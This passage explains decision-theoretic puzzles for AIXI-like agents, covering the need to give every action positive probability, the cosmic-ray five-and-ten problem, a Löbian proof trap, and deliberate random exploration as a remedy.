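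A universal agent never gives an action zero probability. Wyeth notes that self-reflective AIXI's mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues make this an explicit condition, the "grain of uncertainty", which a class of universes meets if it includes one that produces actions and percepts uniformly at random. Everitt and colleagues likewise require their agent's model to leave every action possible. An action's probability can shrink towards zero as the agent learns, but the agent can always divide by it to calculate probabilities conditional on that action.

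The answer may still be a poor guide. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would have other bad consequences. In the choice between bills, the agent might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being damaged each day. A damaged agent picks either bill with equal probability and then loses it, while an undamaged agent expects to take the ten only once in a million days. Given that it takes the ten, the agent is therefore about 50 times as likely to be damaged as undamaged, so it values the ten at about 20 cents and takes the five.

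The agent's forecast is accurate, since on most days when it takes the ten, it is damaged. But it avoids the ten only because of this forecast, and an undamaged agent that took the ten would keep it. Learning doesn't help, because every time the agent takes the five, it confirms what it believes about itself. A causal agent would use the ordinary 1 in 10,000 chance of damage, value the ten at \$9.999 and take it.

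More thinking doesn't necessarily help either, as a version with logical proofs shows. Suppose an agent takes the five if it can prove the statement "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing".

1. If it found such a proof, it would take the five and get five dollars.
2. The statement would then be true. Its second half would hold because logic counts any "if" sentence as true when its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
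3. The agent can prove steps 1 and 2, so it can prove that the statement is true if it is provable.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, anything for which this holds is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Agents related to AIXI don't choose by searching for proofs, so this trap doesn't apply to them directly. The trap resembles the cosmic-ray case because a low estimate of an action's value keeps the agent from taking that action, which then makes the estimate look right. Demski and Garrabrant add that a little uncertainty about hardware makes the estimate well defined but doesn't make it reasonable.

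They suggest that the agent could deliberately take each action with a small probability. Suppose the undamaged agent picks a bill at random on 1% of days and knows this. If it takes the ten, it is then about 100 times as likely to be experimenting as to be damaged, so it values the ten at about \$9.90 and takes it. In repeated games, it also learns from the experiments what the ten is really worth. The remedy is less suitable for an agent beside an anvil. Wyeth also leaves open what happens to self-reflective AIXI when learning drives the probabilities of some of its actions close to zero.
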